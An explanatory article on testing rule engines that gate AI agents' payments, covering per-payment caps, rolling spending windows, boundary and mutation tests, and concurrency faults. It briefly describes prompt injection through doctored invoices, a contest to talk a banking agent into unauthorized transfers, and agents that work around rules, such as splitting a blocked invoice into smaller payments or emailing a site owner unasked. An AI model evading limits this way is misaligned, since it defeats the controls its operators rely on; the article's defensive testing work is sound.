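# Testing the Rules That Gate AI Agents' Payments Before Deployment

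## The rules that gate an agent's payments, and what testing them means

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and carries them out by operating other software. Some firms now let agents pay invoices, issue refunds or transfer money between accounts. Nobody can predict a language model's choices with certainty, so these firms put a rule set between the agent and the payment system. A rule set is a list of explicit conditions that determine whether a proposed payment may go ahead, such as a cap on each payment, a list of approved payees or a daily total. Testing a rule set before deployment means checking whether it stops the payments it should stop and allows the rest.

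Such controls are already on the market. In May 2026 Robinhood announced a virtual card for its customers' agents with an optional monthly cap (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood launches agentic trading, announces credit card for AI agents*). The payments company Rain followed in June with limits on amount, frequency and payee, which it describes in *Introducing the Agent Control Layer*.

### From tool call to payment

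An agent cannot move money by itself. It sends a tool call, a structured request that names a piece of software and the values to run it with, such as the supplier to pay, the amount, and the account to pay from. A policy engine, which is software outside the agent's reasoning, intercepts the call. It applies the rules to the call and any stored state they need, such as the payee list and the record of recent payments, and returns a verdict of allow, block, or ask a person. The payment system receives the instruction only if the policy engine allows the call or a person approves it.

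Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, writes this step as a function, authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L). T is the tool call, P a credential that lists what the agent may do and up to what limits, and Π the rules. D is the decision (ALLOW, DENY or ESCALATE) and L a signed log entry. The same inputs always give the same D, because no language model takes part in the evaluation, and if the credential has expired or the engine cannot find the rules, D is DENY. In one of Uchibeke's examples an agent with a limit of $100 per payment proposes a $500 charge in perfectly good form, and the engine denies it by comparing two numbers. (Uchibeke founded the company that makes the software, which does not yet implement ESCALATE.)

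The engine is kept outside the model because of prompt injection, which is text that someone places in material an agent reads to make the agent act for someone other than its user. Amazon Web Services' *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that language models do not robustly separate commands from data. A doctored invoice can therefore change what the agent asks for, but the engine will still find that a payment of 500 exceeds a limit of 100.

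All of this depends on every payment going through the engine, which Uchibeke concedes the algorithm alone cannot prove. Wang (2026), in *AESP*, a payment protocol for agents, states that the guarantee is void if a compromised agent can reach the functions that sign payments. Wang also requires that the engine take the amount and payee from the payment it is about to sign, regardless of what the agent declared, and that the agent have no way to write to the stored counters. A test that feeds calls straight into the engine checks none of these conditions.

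### Four rules for an agent that pays suppliers

Take an invented firm whose agent pays its suppliers under four rules.

| Rule | A payment may go ahead only if | What the engine must know |
|---|---|---|
| A | it is at most $500 | the present call |
| B | payments in any rolling 24 hours, this one included, total at most $2,000 | the present call, and the amounts and times of earlier payments |
| C | there are at most five payments in any ten minutes, this one included | the present call, and the times of earlier payments |
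| D | the payee is on the approved list | the present call and the list |

A rolling window looks back a fixed length of time from the present action. A calendar window resets at a fixed moment such as midnight, so a daily total built on one would let the agent spend $2,000 just before midnight and another $2,000 just after. "Payments" here means every payment the engine has allowed, whether or not the bank has finished processing it, and a payment made exactly 24 hours ago (or, for rule C, exactly ten minutes ago) has left the window. The wording of the rules doesn't settle either of these points, so someone at the firm has to decide them. Otherwise, a tester cannot call any verdict wrong in a case that depends on them.

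Suppose the agent paid $480 at 16:00 on Monday, then $450 at 10:00 and $390 at 11:30 on Tuesday. At 14:00 on Tuesday it proposes paying $420 to a paper merchant on the list. The engine allows the payment because the amount is under $500, the 24-hour total would be $1,740, the agent has made no other payment in the last ten minutes, and the merchant is on the list. At 14:20 the agent proposes paying $300 to a courier, also on the list. This payment passes rules A, C and D, but it would bring the 24-hour total to $2,040, so the engine blocks it under rule B.

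At 16:00, Monday's $480 drops out of the window, so the same $300 call would bring the total to $1,560 and pass. The correct verdict for an identical call can therefore change under B or C, but not under A or D unless the list changes. A test of A or D needs only one call and one expected verdict, while a test of B or C needs a sequence of calls with specified times and checks the engine's memory of earlier calls as well as its arithmetic.

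Cedar, an open-source policy language that Amazon developed, looks at one request at a time and gives the same request the same answer. For rules that depend on earlier requests, Amazon released a second language, Dogwood. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), these rules require the engine to track events, can take longer to evaluate as the log grows, and lose the formal analysis that Cedar supports. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives examples much like rules B and C. One forbids a fourth transfer within five minutes, and another forbids transfers once their sum over five minutes reaches 3,000. Both count within a single session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier, so a new session starts from zero, whereas the invented firm's rule B covers all the agent's payments.

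Doing without history is worse, because with only A and D in force, the agent could send $500 to an approved payee forty times in an afternoon. Uchibeke acknowledges that the engine evaluates each call independently, so a series of small permitted payments can exceed a total limit. The sample credential in the same paper lists a daily cap of $25,000, but the published algorithm keeps no running total to compare with it. Unless another component supplies that total, the cap can't be enforced, so a limit listed in a configuration file still needs to be tested.

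### Default deny, and why one prohibition is enough

Real rule sets mix permissions and prohibitions, so the engine needs a way to combine them. Cedar denies a request if any prohibition matches it. Otherwise, Cedar allows the request if any permission matches, and denies it if nothing does. This last step is called default deny, and it blocks actions that nobody thought to write a rule for.

The firm could write rule D as a permission ("the agent may pay anyone on this list") and A, B and C as prohibitions. A payment to someone not on the list then fails because no permission covers it, and a $600 payment to an approved supplier fails because rule A overrides the permission. Cedar's designers argue that this arrangement makes policies easier to read. Only a permission can grant access, so a reader knows that anything the policies don't mention is denied. A prohibition overrides every permission,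 so a reader can understand it without checking the other policies. If a colleague later adds a broad permission for urgent invoices, the $500 limit still applies.

When Cedar cannot evaluate a policy, perhaps because a value is missing, it skips that policy and reports the error alongside the verdict. Its designers feared that otherwise one faulty policy added to a hundred working ones would block everything. But if the firm passes the 24-hour total to Cedar as a field of the request and that field arrives empty, Cedar skips Rule B, written as a prohibition, and the permission lets the payment through unless the surrounding application inspects the error report. If the firm had written all four rules as conditions inside a single permission, the same error would have made Cedar skip that permission, and default deny would have blocked the payment. The two versions give the same verdict on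 every well-formed call, so only a test with a malformed call can distinguish them. Unlike Cedar, Uchibeke's engine denies whatever it cannot evaluate.

### Wrongful allows and wrongful blocks

A verdict is a wrongful allow if it lets through an action the written policy forbids, and a wrongful block if it stops an action the policy permits.

The cost of a wrongful allow depends on which rule failed and which ones still hold. If the engine stops enforcing D, a thief can collect at most $2,000 in any 24 hours, because B still holds. If it stops enforcing B, the agent can spend up to $360,000 a day, in five payments of $500 every ten minutes, though only to approved payees. If only A fails, the worst case is one payment of $2,000 instead of four of $500. A team short of time might prioritize its tests by these potential losses, starting with B.

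A wrongful block usually does less harm than a wrongful allow, because a supplier waits or an employee pays by hand. But one misplaced prohibition can cause many wrongful blocks. In an example from Amazon's article on Cedar, one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold-tier customers, while another prohibits refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. The prohibition overrides the permission, so no gold customer gets a refund. People notice wrongful blocks because unpaid suppliers complain, but a wrongful allow looks like any other payment until someone reconciles the accounts, so ordinary use is a poor way to find it.

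The two error rates need to be read together. Wang sets a target for each, as hypotheses for experiments. The engine should automatically block at least 90% of unauthorized transactions, and it should block or escalate at most 5% of legitimate ones. Given 1,000 legitimate payments and 10 unauthorized ones, an engine exactly on target blocks nine of the unauthorized payments and interrupts 50 legitimate ones, so most of its interventions affect legitimate payments. Escalating those 50 instead of blocking them creates work for a reviewer, which Wang counts separately as a burden. Amazon's article warns of approval fatigue where human review becomes the main control.

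### What a test can examine

The most direct question for a tester is whether the code matches the written rule. The engine might reset rule B's total at midnight, or compare with "less than" where the policy has "at most". The refund limit in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* differs from its description in this second way. To check for such errors, the tester needs only the policy and the engine, and each case has a right answer.

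The written rules also need testing against what the firm wants. NIST's *Access Control Policy Tool* points out that correct enforcement rests on the premise that the specification is correct. If the firm's cleaning contractor bills $650 a month, Rule A, applied exactly as written, blocks that bill every month. If the agent pays $480 to an approved supplier to whom the firm owes nothing, all four rules allow it. Neither verdict is wrongful under the definitions above, because the written policy is the standard, and a test suite that takes its expected verdicts from that policy will mark both as correct.

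Uchibeke's public contest, in which participants tried to talk a banking agent into unauthorized transfers, shows how different these two questions can be. On the easiest level, which had high limits and no restriction on payees, the engine allowed 581 of the 586 attempts that reached it. The engine was enforcing rules that permitted nearly everything, so these figures don't point to a bug.

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, go further and argue that no fixed rule can be right for a general-purpose assistant. A rule that permits the tool that sends money lets an attacker exploit it even when the user only wants an inbox summary, but forbidding the tool would stop the user from refunding a friend. They accept that fixed rules suit agents with a single purpose, and paying suppliers is such a purpose. Their objection becomes stronger as a firm gives the same agent more jobs.

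Testing the rule engine alone does not show how an agent will respond when a payment is blocked. If Rule A blocks a $900 invoice, the agent may stop, tell someone, or send two payments of $450, each of which passes. The engine has worked correctly in all three cases. Agents can work around a rule even when no attacker is involved. Tiffany and colleagues describe agents that drift from their task or improvise workarounds, including a web-browsing agent that met a "not found" message, found the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails. Their engine returns each denial to the agent so that it can correct itself. This avoids interrupting the user, but when the rule caps amounts, an obvious correction is to send a smaller payment. Wang's protocol sends failed checks to a person instead.

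The main approaches to testing differ in which of these problems they address. Edge tests and simulated transaction streams mainly check whether the code matches the written rule. Edge tests use boundary values, which are inputs exactly where the correct verdict changes or the nearest value on either side ($499.99, $500.00 and $500.01 for rule A). Simulated streams are artificial sequences of transactions with violations planted at known places, and they suit rules B and C. A regression suite, a stored set of cases with expected verdicts that the team reruns at every change, helps catch later edits that break the match. Replay runs recorded actions through a new rule set to see what its verdicts would have been, and shadow mode evaluates a rule on live traffic and logs its verdict without enforcing it. Both mostly test whether the rule suits the firm, since real traffic contains the $650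 cleaning bill that nobody remembered when writing rule A. Analysis and proof treat the rules as formulas and reason about all possible calls at once. They mainly compare the coded rules with stated requirements, but they can also expose a rule that permits everything or nothing, which the firm almost certainly did not intend. Paid attackers concentrate on the agent and the ways around the rule, and their approach depends least on someone having thought of the case beforehand.

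## Testing limits on a single payment at their edges

Rule A, the $500 cap on each payment, is a single comparison, so a team can test it like any other code. The best reason to do so is that its verdicts are deterministic. If the engine allows a $500.00 payment today, it will allow the same call tomorrow unless someone changes the rule or the engine. To test how a language model handles that payment, a tester would have to repeat the request many times and report a rate.

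A tester also needs very few cases. Suppose the code allows any payment at or below a threshold the tester doesn't know. If the engine allows $500.00 and blocks $500.01, the threshold must be $500.00, and the tester knows the verdict for every other amount without trying it. The calls cost almost nothing. In *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy 实战* (2026), a Chinese-language lab exercise on Amazon's policy engine, each refund call took about a second and some fifty calls cost around one cent.

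This reasoning holds only if the code has a single threshold. If a programmer left in an exception for one supplier, both tests would pass without detecting it.

### Two values or three

Testers usually choose these cases by boundary value analysis. Hamburg and Roman, in *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus*, explain the version taught by the International Software Testing Qualifications Board. The tester divides the possible inputs into ranges within which every value should get the same treatment, then finds the lowest and highest value of each range. For rule A, one range ends at $500.00 and the next begins at $500.01. Two-value analysis tests those two amounts. Three-value analysis also tests the neighbours on both sides of each, which normally makes four amounts in total, here $499.99, $500.00, $500.01 and $500.02.

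The table gives the verdicts for the correct rule and for six faulty versions, with wrong verdicts in bold.

| The code allows a payment if the amount is | $499.99 | $500.00 | $500.01 | $500.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at most $500.00 (correct) | allow | allow | block | block |
| less than $500.00 | allow | **block** | block | block |
| equal to $500.00 | **block** | allow | block | block |
| not equal to $500.00 | allow | **block** | **allow** | **allow** |
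| at least $500.00 | **block** | allow | **allow** | **allow** |
| more than $500.00 | **block** | **block** | **allow** | **allow** |
| anything except $500.01 | allow | allow | block | **allow** |

If a limit is meant to allow payments up to and including $500.00 but is written as "less than $500.00", it gives the wrong result only at exactly $500.00. Tests at $499 and $501 would pass and miss the error. Random testing is little better, because there are 50,000 possible amounts from one cent to $500.00, and a thousand random picks would include $500.00 only about 2% of the time.

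Two-value analysis catches that error but misses a limit miscoded as "equal to $500.00", because the faulty code correctly allows $500.00 and blocks $500.01. A test at $499.99 exposes the mistake. Hamburg and Roman count ten ways to choose the wrong comparison for a minimum length of six characters. Testing two values exposes eight of them, and testing the two further values exposes the rest. Hamburg and Roman let the tester decide whether the risk justifies the extra cases.

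For a payment cap, the extra cases add little work, and they don't need to be next to the edge. A $120 payment would also expose the faulty rule "equal to $500.00", and a $900 payment would expose "anything except $500.01". Most teams will already have a few ordinary payments like these in the suite, but they tend to leave out the two edge values.

### The refund limit in Amazon's documentation

An April 2026 copy of AWS's page on Cedar policies describes a refund tool with a limit of "$500 or less", but the policy below it allows a refund only if the amount is strictly less than 500. A customer owed exactly $500 would get nothing, and because prices and refunds are often round numbers, this would happen far more often than one time in 50,000. By October 2026, AWS's central collection of example policies was its *Policy authoring guide*, which did not include this example, so the mismatch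 may no longer be in the live documentation.

A May 2026 copy of AWS's *Policy Integration Examples* makes the same mistake twice. It describes transfers "up to $50,000" for premium users and "up to $10,000" for standard users, but the code for both uses a strict less-than, which excludes the limit itself. Two other AWS pages match the code to the wording. *Writing policies in natural language* has "less than $500" in both the sentence and the code, and *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* shows an AI tool translating "$2,500 or less" into the correct comparison. These are teaching examples, but people copy them, and the error is easy to miss in a quick reading.

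The sample tests wouldn't catch it either. *Policy Integration Examples* tests a $500 limit with refunds of $450 and $750, and AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* tests a $1,000 limit with $500 and $2,000. In both cases, a rule with any limit between the two test amounts would pass. The Chinese lab did test the edge of its own rule, which permits refunds under $1,000. The engine allowed $999.99 and denied $1,000.00.

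The denials that *Policy Integration Examples* expects may also have the wrong cause, because its policy covers a tool called RefundTarget while its sample calls go to RefundTool. Default deny would refuse a call to an uncovered tool at any amount, so the $750 test could pass even if the engine never applied the limit. The page's helper function for running a suite makes this easier to miss, because it records every response marked as an error as a denial. A tester who expects a block should therefore check the engine's log for the reason, and pair each blocked call with an allowed one that differs only in the amount.

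### Other edges of an amount

Rule A has an upper limit but no lower one. As written, it permits a payment of minus $100, since minus 100 is at most 500. The engine in the Chinese lab allowed exactly that amount under its $1,000 limit. What happens next depends on the payment system, which might reject the call or treat it as a credit. If the engine adds the negative amount to the 24-hour total, rule B also suffers, because the total falls by $100 and the agent can spend that much more. A payment of zero moves no money but still uses up one of the five payments that rule C permits in ten minutes. The firm should decide what it wants here and add a lower limit with its own edge, perhaps at $0.00 and $0.01. (The Chinese lab has a test labelled "zero", but it used $0.01.)

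The amount's type matters as well as its size. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the rule receives a whole number if the tool declares the amount as an integer, a decimal if it declares a "number", and text if it declares a string. Cedar uses different operators to compare whole numbers and decimals. In the Chinese lab, the tool expected a decimal. The engine allowed 500.0 but returned an evaluation error when the amount arrived as 500 or as the text "500".

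This can produce a misleading result at the edge, because a program written in JavaScript sends 500.00 as 500. The tester would then see $499.99 pass while $500.00 and $500.01 fail, as if the rule used a strict less-than. Only the error report shows that $500.00 failed because of its format, not the comparison. If the firm has written rule A as a prohibition, Cedar skips it after such an error, so a payment of $600 sent as a whole number could pass while $600.01 fails, unless something else rejects the malformed call first.

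A missing amount raises the same issue. A rule can check that a field is present before using it, as AWS's *Common policy patterns* does for a shipping address. The suite needs a call with no amount to confirm that this check exists and that the call is blocked.

Confusing dollars with cents changes the limit by a factor of a hundred. Suppose the limit should be $500. If the rule compares the amount with 500 and the tool sends cents, the engine blocks everything above $5, and people complain within the hour. If the rule uses 50,000, meaning cents, and the tool sends dollars, the cap becomes $50,000 and nobody complains. A test that also uses 50,000 to mean $500 will pass because it repeats the rule's mistake. To catch the error, the tester has to start from an invoice, let the agent's real tool build the call, and check how much money the payment system would send.

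The declared type also determines the next value after the edge. The tool in *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* takes whole dollars, so the value after 500 is 501 and a test at $500.01 is impossible. For such a tool, "less than 501" and "at most 500" allow the same payments. If someone later changes the tool to accept cents, the first rule will also allow payments from $500.01 to $500.99.

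Currency conversion produces fractions of a cent. An invoice for €460.37 at a rate of 1.0861 comes to $500.007857. If the software rounds to the nearest cent, rule A blocks the payment at $500.01. If it drops the extra digits, the payment goes through at $500.00. If it does neither, the amount has six decimal places. Cedar decimals have at most four, as AWS's *Limitations* explains, and Cedar generates an error when it reads text with more. The written rule needs to state how to round and which exchange rate to use. A €460 invoice is worth $499.61 at a rate of 1.0861, but $500.48 if the rate reaches 1.0880 before the bank settles the payment. A more basic fault occurs when the engine ignores the currency field and compares only the number, which lets €500, worth $543.05, pass as 500.

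Fees added after the check cause a similar gap. If the agent proposes $490 and the bank adds a $15 wire fee, $505 leaves the account. The firm has to decide whether "payment" in rule A includes the fee. If it does, this payment breaks the rule. Wang requires the engine to read the amount from the payment it is about to sign, which would catch a fee that the firm's own software adds, but not one the bank deducts later.

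Fees also have edges, sometimes at different amounts from those in the written rule. Hamburg and Roman describe a bank that charges 1% of each trade, with a minimum of €1, rounded to the nearest cent. The rule changes at €100.00, but tests at €100.00 and €100.01 don't reveal the change because the fee is €1.00 for both. The fee first differs at €100.50, where 1% rounds up to €1.01. A tester has to choose amounts at which a wrong rule would produce a visibly different result.

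### Several rules at once

Boundary value analysis works on one ordered quantity at a time. Rule D has no edge to test because payees have no order. A tester can instead try a payee on the list, one that has never been on it, and a name that differs from a listed one only by a capital letter or a space. Hamburg and Roman also say their method does not readily apply when the verdict depends on several variables, as it does for the whole rule set.

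A decision table lists each combination of satisfied and broken rules with its correct verdict. The four rules make 16 combinations, and only the one that satisfies every rule leads to an allow. Listing the other 15 adds little if every broken rule leads to a block, but it is useful when broken rules lead to different verdicts. Suppose the firm decides that payments over $500 should go to a person, while payments to unlisted payees should still be blocked. A $600 payment to an unlisted payee then has two conflicting verdicts, and whoever fills in the table has to choose between them.

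A new rule can also move the edge between allowed and blocked payments. The Chinese lab had a rule permitting refunds under $1,000 and added one prohibiting refunds of $500 or more. The engine then allowed $499.99 and denied $500.00, $750.00 and $1,000.00. An existing test that expected $999.99 to be allowed would now fail. Once someone corrects that test, the expected result is a block on both sides of $1,000, so the tests there can no longer detect an error in the permission. The team has to work out the edges again whenever it adds a rule.

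The number of combinations grows quickly with more values. Three values for each of five inputs give 243 combinations. The fifth input is the expiry of the credential that lets the agent make payments.

| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $500.00 | $499.99 | $500.01 |
| 24-hour total, this payment included | $2,000.00 | $1,999.99 | $2,000.01 |
| Payments in ten minutes, this one included | five | four | six |
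| Payee | joined the list today | on the list for a year | not on the list |
| Agent's credential | expires in a minute | valid for a month | expired |

Only the values in the last column should cause a block. Of the 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 combinations, the rules should allow 32 and block 211.

Pairwise testing reduces the number of tests by requiring only that, for any two inputs, every combination of their values appears in at least one test. Two inputs have nine combinations, so at least nine tests are needed. Eleven are enough here to cover every combination. The first test is 00000, meaning that every input takes the value in column 0. The next five are 01112 and its rotations (20111, 12011 and so on), and the last five are 02221 and its rotations.

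The eleven tests have a weakness, though, because one broken rule is enough to block a payment. Test 00000 should result in an allow and sets the amount to exactly $500.00, so it exposes a strict less-than. Swapping columns 0 and 1 still leaves every pair covered, but then every test with $500.00 also includes another value that causes a block, so the strict less-than passes all eleven tests.

Even in the original arrangement, some faults stay hidden. Suppose a programmer mistakenly lets payees added to the list today bypass the limit on the 24-hour total. The suite tests such a payee with a total of $2,000.01, but in that test the amount is also too high and the credential has expired. The engine correctly blocks the payment for those two reasons, so the exemption goes unnoticed. A log of which rules blocked each payment would reveal it.

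Running all 243 combinations is better for a rule set this small. At one second per call, that takes about four minutes, plus the time to set up earlier payments for rules B and C. Ten inputs with three values each would make 59,049 combinations and take more than 16 hours. At that size, pairwise testing starts to be worthwhile despite the faults it can miss.

### Planting faults to test the tests

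When every test in a suite passes, the rules may be correct or the suite may be too weak to expose their faults. Mutation testing helps to tell which. The tester makes copies of the rules, plants one small fault in each, and runs the suite on every copy. Typical faults are a changed comparison, a shifted limit, a deleted rule or a prohibition turned into a permission. The suite has caught a fault if at least one test fails on that copy; otherwise, the tester has found a specific error that the suite would miss.

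Hamburg and Roman's ten wrong comparisons amount to a small experiment of this kind, in which two test values catch eight of the ten and four values catch them all. The sample tests in *Policy Integration Examples* do worse when the fault is a shifted limit. They use refunds of $450 and $750, and the correct rule is "less than 500". If the calls reach the right tool, which takes whole dollars, both tests pass for any limit from "less than 451" to "less than 750". Of those 300 limits, 299 are wrong.

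The firm could begin with five tests for its four rules. One is an ordinary payment that satisfies all the rules, and each of the others breaks one rule by a wide margin. If the tester deletes any rule, the matching test fails, but if the tester changes "at most" to "less than" in A, B or C, every test still passes. A sixth test catches all three of these faults. It is a $500.00 payment to a listed payee that brings the 24-hour total to exactly $2,000.00 and is the fifth payment in ten minutes. The correct engine allows this payment, and each faulty copy blocks it. Rules B and C also have edges in time.

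Some planted faults don't change any verdict, so no test can catch them. For example, changing "at most 500" to "less than 501" has no effect if the payment tool accepts only whole dollars. Someone has to decide whether each fault the suite missed matters, and this is most of the human work in mutation testing. For a rule set with a few dozen comparisons, it takes perhaps an afternoon. The score also depends on which faults the tester plants, and most mutation testing tools plant small edits to existing rules. A suite that catches all of these edits can still miss the absence of a rule, such as the lower limit that rule A lacks.

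### When the written limit is wrong

The main objection to edge tests is that they don't catch errors in the written limit. If a manager meant $500 but typed $5,000, the tester will try $5,000.00 and $5,000.01, see the first allowed and the second blocked, and report that the rule works. Planted faults don't expose the mistake either, because they test the suite against the same written limit.

Sometimes the text contradicts itself. The consultancy Xebia gives an example of an agent with one tool for expenses "up to $50" and another for expenses "from $50 to $200", so an expense of exactly $50 belongs to both. The accompanying policy allows the first tool only for amounts under $50 and explicitly prohibits it from $50 upwards. Unlike with a typing error such as the $5,000 limit, it is unclear whether blocking the first tool at $50 is wrong. It is wrong according to the first description,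 but the second suggests that the other tool should handle the expense. Boundary analysis reveals the overlap because it makes the tester ask for a verdict at exactly $50.

Generating the rules with software doesn't remove the problem. AWS's article on its translation tool says that validation can show a policy is well formed but cannot confirm that it matches what its author meant, and leaves that judgment to the document's owner. If a team also generates its expected verdicts from the sentence that produced the rule, the test compares two readings of that sentence, and both can be accurate even if the sentence states the wrong limit.

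A partial remedy is to show the edge cases to the person who set the limit, without showing them the rule. Should the agent pay an invoice for $500.00 by itself? What about $500.01, or $490 with a $15 fee? A manager who meant $500 will notice the mistake if $5,000.00 is on the list of payments that go through. The questions take a few minutes, and the answers give the tester expected verdicts that don't come from the written rule.

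## Testing limits that add up over time

Rules B and C depend on earlier payments, so each of their test cases is a sequence of payments, each with a time, amount, payee and expected verdict.

Some faults appear only in a sequence of payments. The firm counts only payments that the engine has allowed, so a blocked payment should not change the total. To check this, a tester spends $1,800 in four payments and then proposes $400, which the engine should block. The tester then proposes $200, which should pass because it brings the total to exactly $2,000. An engine that adds each amount before checking it, and doesn't subtract it after a block, would have a total of $2,200 and block the $200 payment.

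### The running total as a formula

Each allowed payment i has an amount aᵢ and a time tᵢ. Rule B allows the agent to pay an amount a at time t when S(t) + a ≤ $2,000, where S(t) is the total of the earlier payments inside the window.

| Window | S(t) adds up aᵢ for every allowed payment with |
|---|---|
| Rolling | t − 24 hours < tᵢ ≤ t |
| Calendar | m(t) ≤ tᵢ ≤ t, where m(t) is the most recent midnight |

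The rolling formula has "<" on the left because the firm decided that a payment exactly 24 hours old is outside the window. Rule C works the same way, but with a count instead of a sum, ten minutes instead of 24 hours, and a limit of five.

A calendar window is easier to build than a rolling one because the engine keeps only a single total and resets it to zero at midnight. For an exact rolling window, the engine must store the time and amount of each payment so that it can subtract the payment 24 hours later. A programmer asked for a "daily limit" may well build the calendar version.

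Card issuers offer both kinds of window. Lithic's *Velocity Limit Rules* has a DAY period, which starts at midnight Eastern time, and a CUSTOM period, which looks back anywhere from ten seconds to about 31 days. Rule B needs CUSTOM set to 86,400 seconds (24 hours), although DAY looks like the obvious choice. Highnote's *Configure velocity controls* includes a 90-day window that combines the two kinds by moving forward in whole UTC days.

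### Eight payments around midnight

Suppose the agent has paid nothing for two days and then makes eight payments of $500, three minutes apart.

| Time | Calendar total with this payment | Rolling total with this payment |
|---|---|---|
| 23:50 | $500, allow | $500, allow |
| 23:53 | $1,000, allow | $1,000, allow |
| 23:56 | $1,500, allow | $1,500, allow |
| 23:59 | $2,000, allow | $2,000, allow |
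| 00:02 | $500, allow | $2,500, block |
| 00:05 | $1,000, allow | $2,500, block |
| 00:08 | $1,500, allow | $2,500, block |
| 00:11 | $2,000, allow | $2,500, block |

Every payment is within rule A's limit, and no ten-minute window contains more than four of them, so all eight pass rules A and C. If the engine wrongly uses calendar days, they pass rule B too, and $4,000 leaves the account in 21 minutes. A correct rolling window blocks the last four payments.

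This test can give a false pass if the tester picks the wrong midnight. Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* and Marqeta's *Velocity controls* both put the start of the day at midnight UTC, which in October is 20:00 in New York. Emburse's *Spending Restrictions* gives midnight Pacific time for US accounts, but also mentions midnight UTC. If a tester in New York runs the eight payments around local midnight and the engine resets at midnight UTC, all eight fall on the same UTC day, so the engine blocks the fifth, as it would with a rolling window.

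A longer sequence avoids the problem. The agent makes four $500 payments at 12:37:20 on Monday, then proposes another $500 at 12:37:19 on Tuesday and again at 12:37:20. The engine should block the earlier call and allow the later one. Any daily reset on a whole minute, in any time zone, falls between Monday's payments and the 12:37:19 call, so a calendar engine wrongly allows that call. The test also catches an engine that saves storage by keeping one subtotal per hour and dropping whole hours at a time. Such an engine could pass if the payments were exactly on the hour, but here it drops Monday's payments too early.

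The engine needs a clock that the tester can set, so that testing a daily limit doesn't take a day. In production, the agent must have no control over that clock, or it could evade the limit by dating its payments a day apart.

### Clock changes, late records and refunds

Code that starts a 24-hour window at "the same time yesterday" is wrong when the clocks change. In New York, the clocks go forward on Sunday 14 March 2027, so 10:30 that morning is only 23 hours after 10:30 on Saturday. If the agent spends its $2,000 at 10:30 on Saturday, this code lets it spend again at 10:30 on Sunday, an hour early. When the clocks go back in autumn, the agent has to wait an hour too long.

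A calendar window in local time does worse that weekend, because Sunday lasts only 23 hours. The agent can spend $2,000 at 23:50 on Saturday, $2,000 during Sunday and $2,000 at 00:10 on Monday, for a total of $6,000 in 23 hours and 20 minutes. An engine that does all its arithmetic in UTC avoids both faults. The cases are still worth running, since a database or library may convert the times without anyone noticing.

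Records of payments can also arrive late. Stripe tells customers that spending can take up to 30 seconds to appear in a card's total, and Lithic describes its totals as "eventually consistent", so spending can sometimes exceed the limit. If the firm's engine worked from totals 30 seconds old, an agent that had spent $1,500 could send ten $500 payments in that time. Each would pass rule B, and also rule C if its count were equally out of date.

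Records that arrive out of order cause a different fault. An engine might keep payments in a queue and remove old ones from the front until it reaches one that is still in the window. Suppose the record of an 11:55 payment arrives late and joins the queue behind a 12:00 payment. At 11:57 the next day, the engine checks the 12:00 payment, which is less than 24 hours old, and stops. The 11:55 payment stays in the total until 12:00, so the engine may wrongly block a new payment by the agent. A tester can check for this by delivering the same records in several orders and comparing the totals.

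The amount of a payment may change after the engine approves it. Stripe notes that later tips and fees can push a card over its limit, and Marqeta's *Controlling spending* gives the example of fuel pumps, where the final charge can exceed the amount first authorized. Suppose the agent has spent $1,550 and the engine approves $450, but the final charge is $520, bringing the total to $2,070. No check at the time of approval could have prevented this, but the engine must add the extra $70 to its running total before it checks the next payment.

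The firm needs to decide whether refunds reduce the running total. In Highnote's *Velocity controls*, refunds and reversals leave it unchanged. The firm's own definition, read literally, has the same effect, because a refunded payment is still one the engine allowed. If the firm wants refunds to free up room, the test suite needs a case where a payment made last week is refunded today. That payment has already left the window, so subtracting it from the current total would let the agent spend too much.

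### Two payments at the same moment

Suppose the agent has spent $1,600 and proposes two payments of $400 at once. The engine checks them in parallel. Each check reads a total of $1,600, adds $400, and gets $2,000, which is exactly the limit. Both payments go through, and the total reaches $2,400. If the engine had recorded the first payment before checking the second, it would have blocked the second.

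The same thing happens if several agents share a budget and each checks only its own spending. *Global Coherence* (2026) gives an example with a shared limit of 10, where two agents each spend 6, for a total of 12, though neither check contains an error. The paper argues that adding more such checks can't help, because none of them has access to the total. Someone has to maintain a common ledger or reserve a share of the budget for each agent.

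An ordinary test will seldom expose this fault, because one check usually finishes a few milliseconds before the other begins. The tester has to pause each check just after it reads the total and let them continue only when both have read it. In a correct engine, the second check may have to wait for the first to finish before it can read the total, and the test should treat that wait as a pass.

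### Reserving money before paying it

The usual remedy is to reserve the amount before sending the payment. The engine then allows a payment only if

spent + reserved + new amount ≤ limit,

and it adds the new amount to the reservations in the same step. In the example, the first $400 becomes a reservation, so the second check gets $1,600 + $400 + $400 = $2,400 and blocks. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) traces the idea to a 1986 method for databases by O'Neil, and points out that an engine which records spending only when a receipt arrives leaves payments uncounted in the meantime. *APEX* (2026), a design for agents that pay for online services, computes the day's spending from "settled or consumed" records. A tester of such a design should therefore check what happens when a new request arrives while an approved payment is still waiting to settle.

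In Wang's AESP, the engine checks the budget and reserves the amount without processing any other request in between. It does this at once for three totals, which cover a rolling 24 hours, a rolling seven days and a calendar month. A test should therefore submit a payment that is within the 24-hour budget but over the monthly one, and check that all three totals stay unchanged. The reservation becomes a debit when the engine returns the signed payment. The engine releases the reservation only if signing fails, because an agent holding a signed payment could still send it.

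Another case to test is an agent that holds signed payments before sending them. Four payments approved on Monday drop out of the 24-hour window by late Tuesday, even if the agent hasn't sent them. If the engine approves four more and the agent then sends all eight, $4,000 leaves the account at once, although every verdict was correct under rule B. The firm can prevent this by making signed payments expire within minutes.

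Failures between approval and payment are harder to handle. In *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, Zhu and Wang (2026; a different Wang) describe a payment request that gets no reply. The controlling software stops waiting and returns the money to the budget, another worker spends it, and then the original payment completes. They argue that no waiting time is long enough to be safe, because the software still can't tell a payment that never happened from one whose confirmation is late. Their protocol keeps the money reserved until there is proof that the payment succeeded or that it did not happen and no longer can. If neither proof arrives, it writes the amount off.

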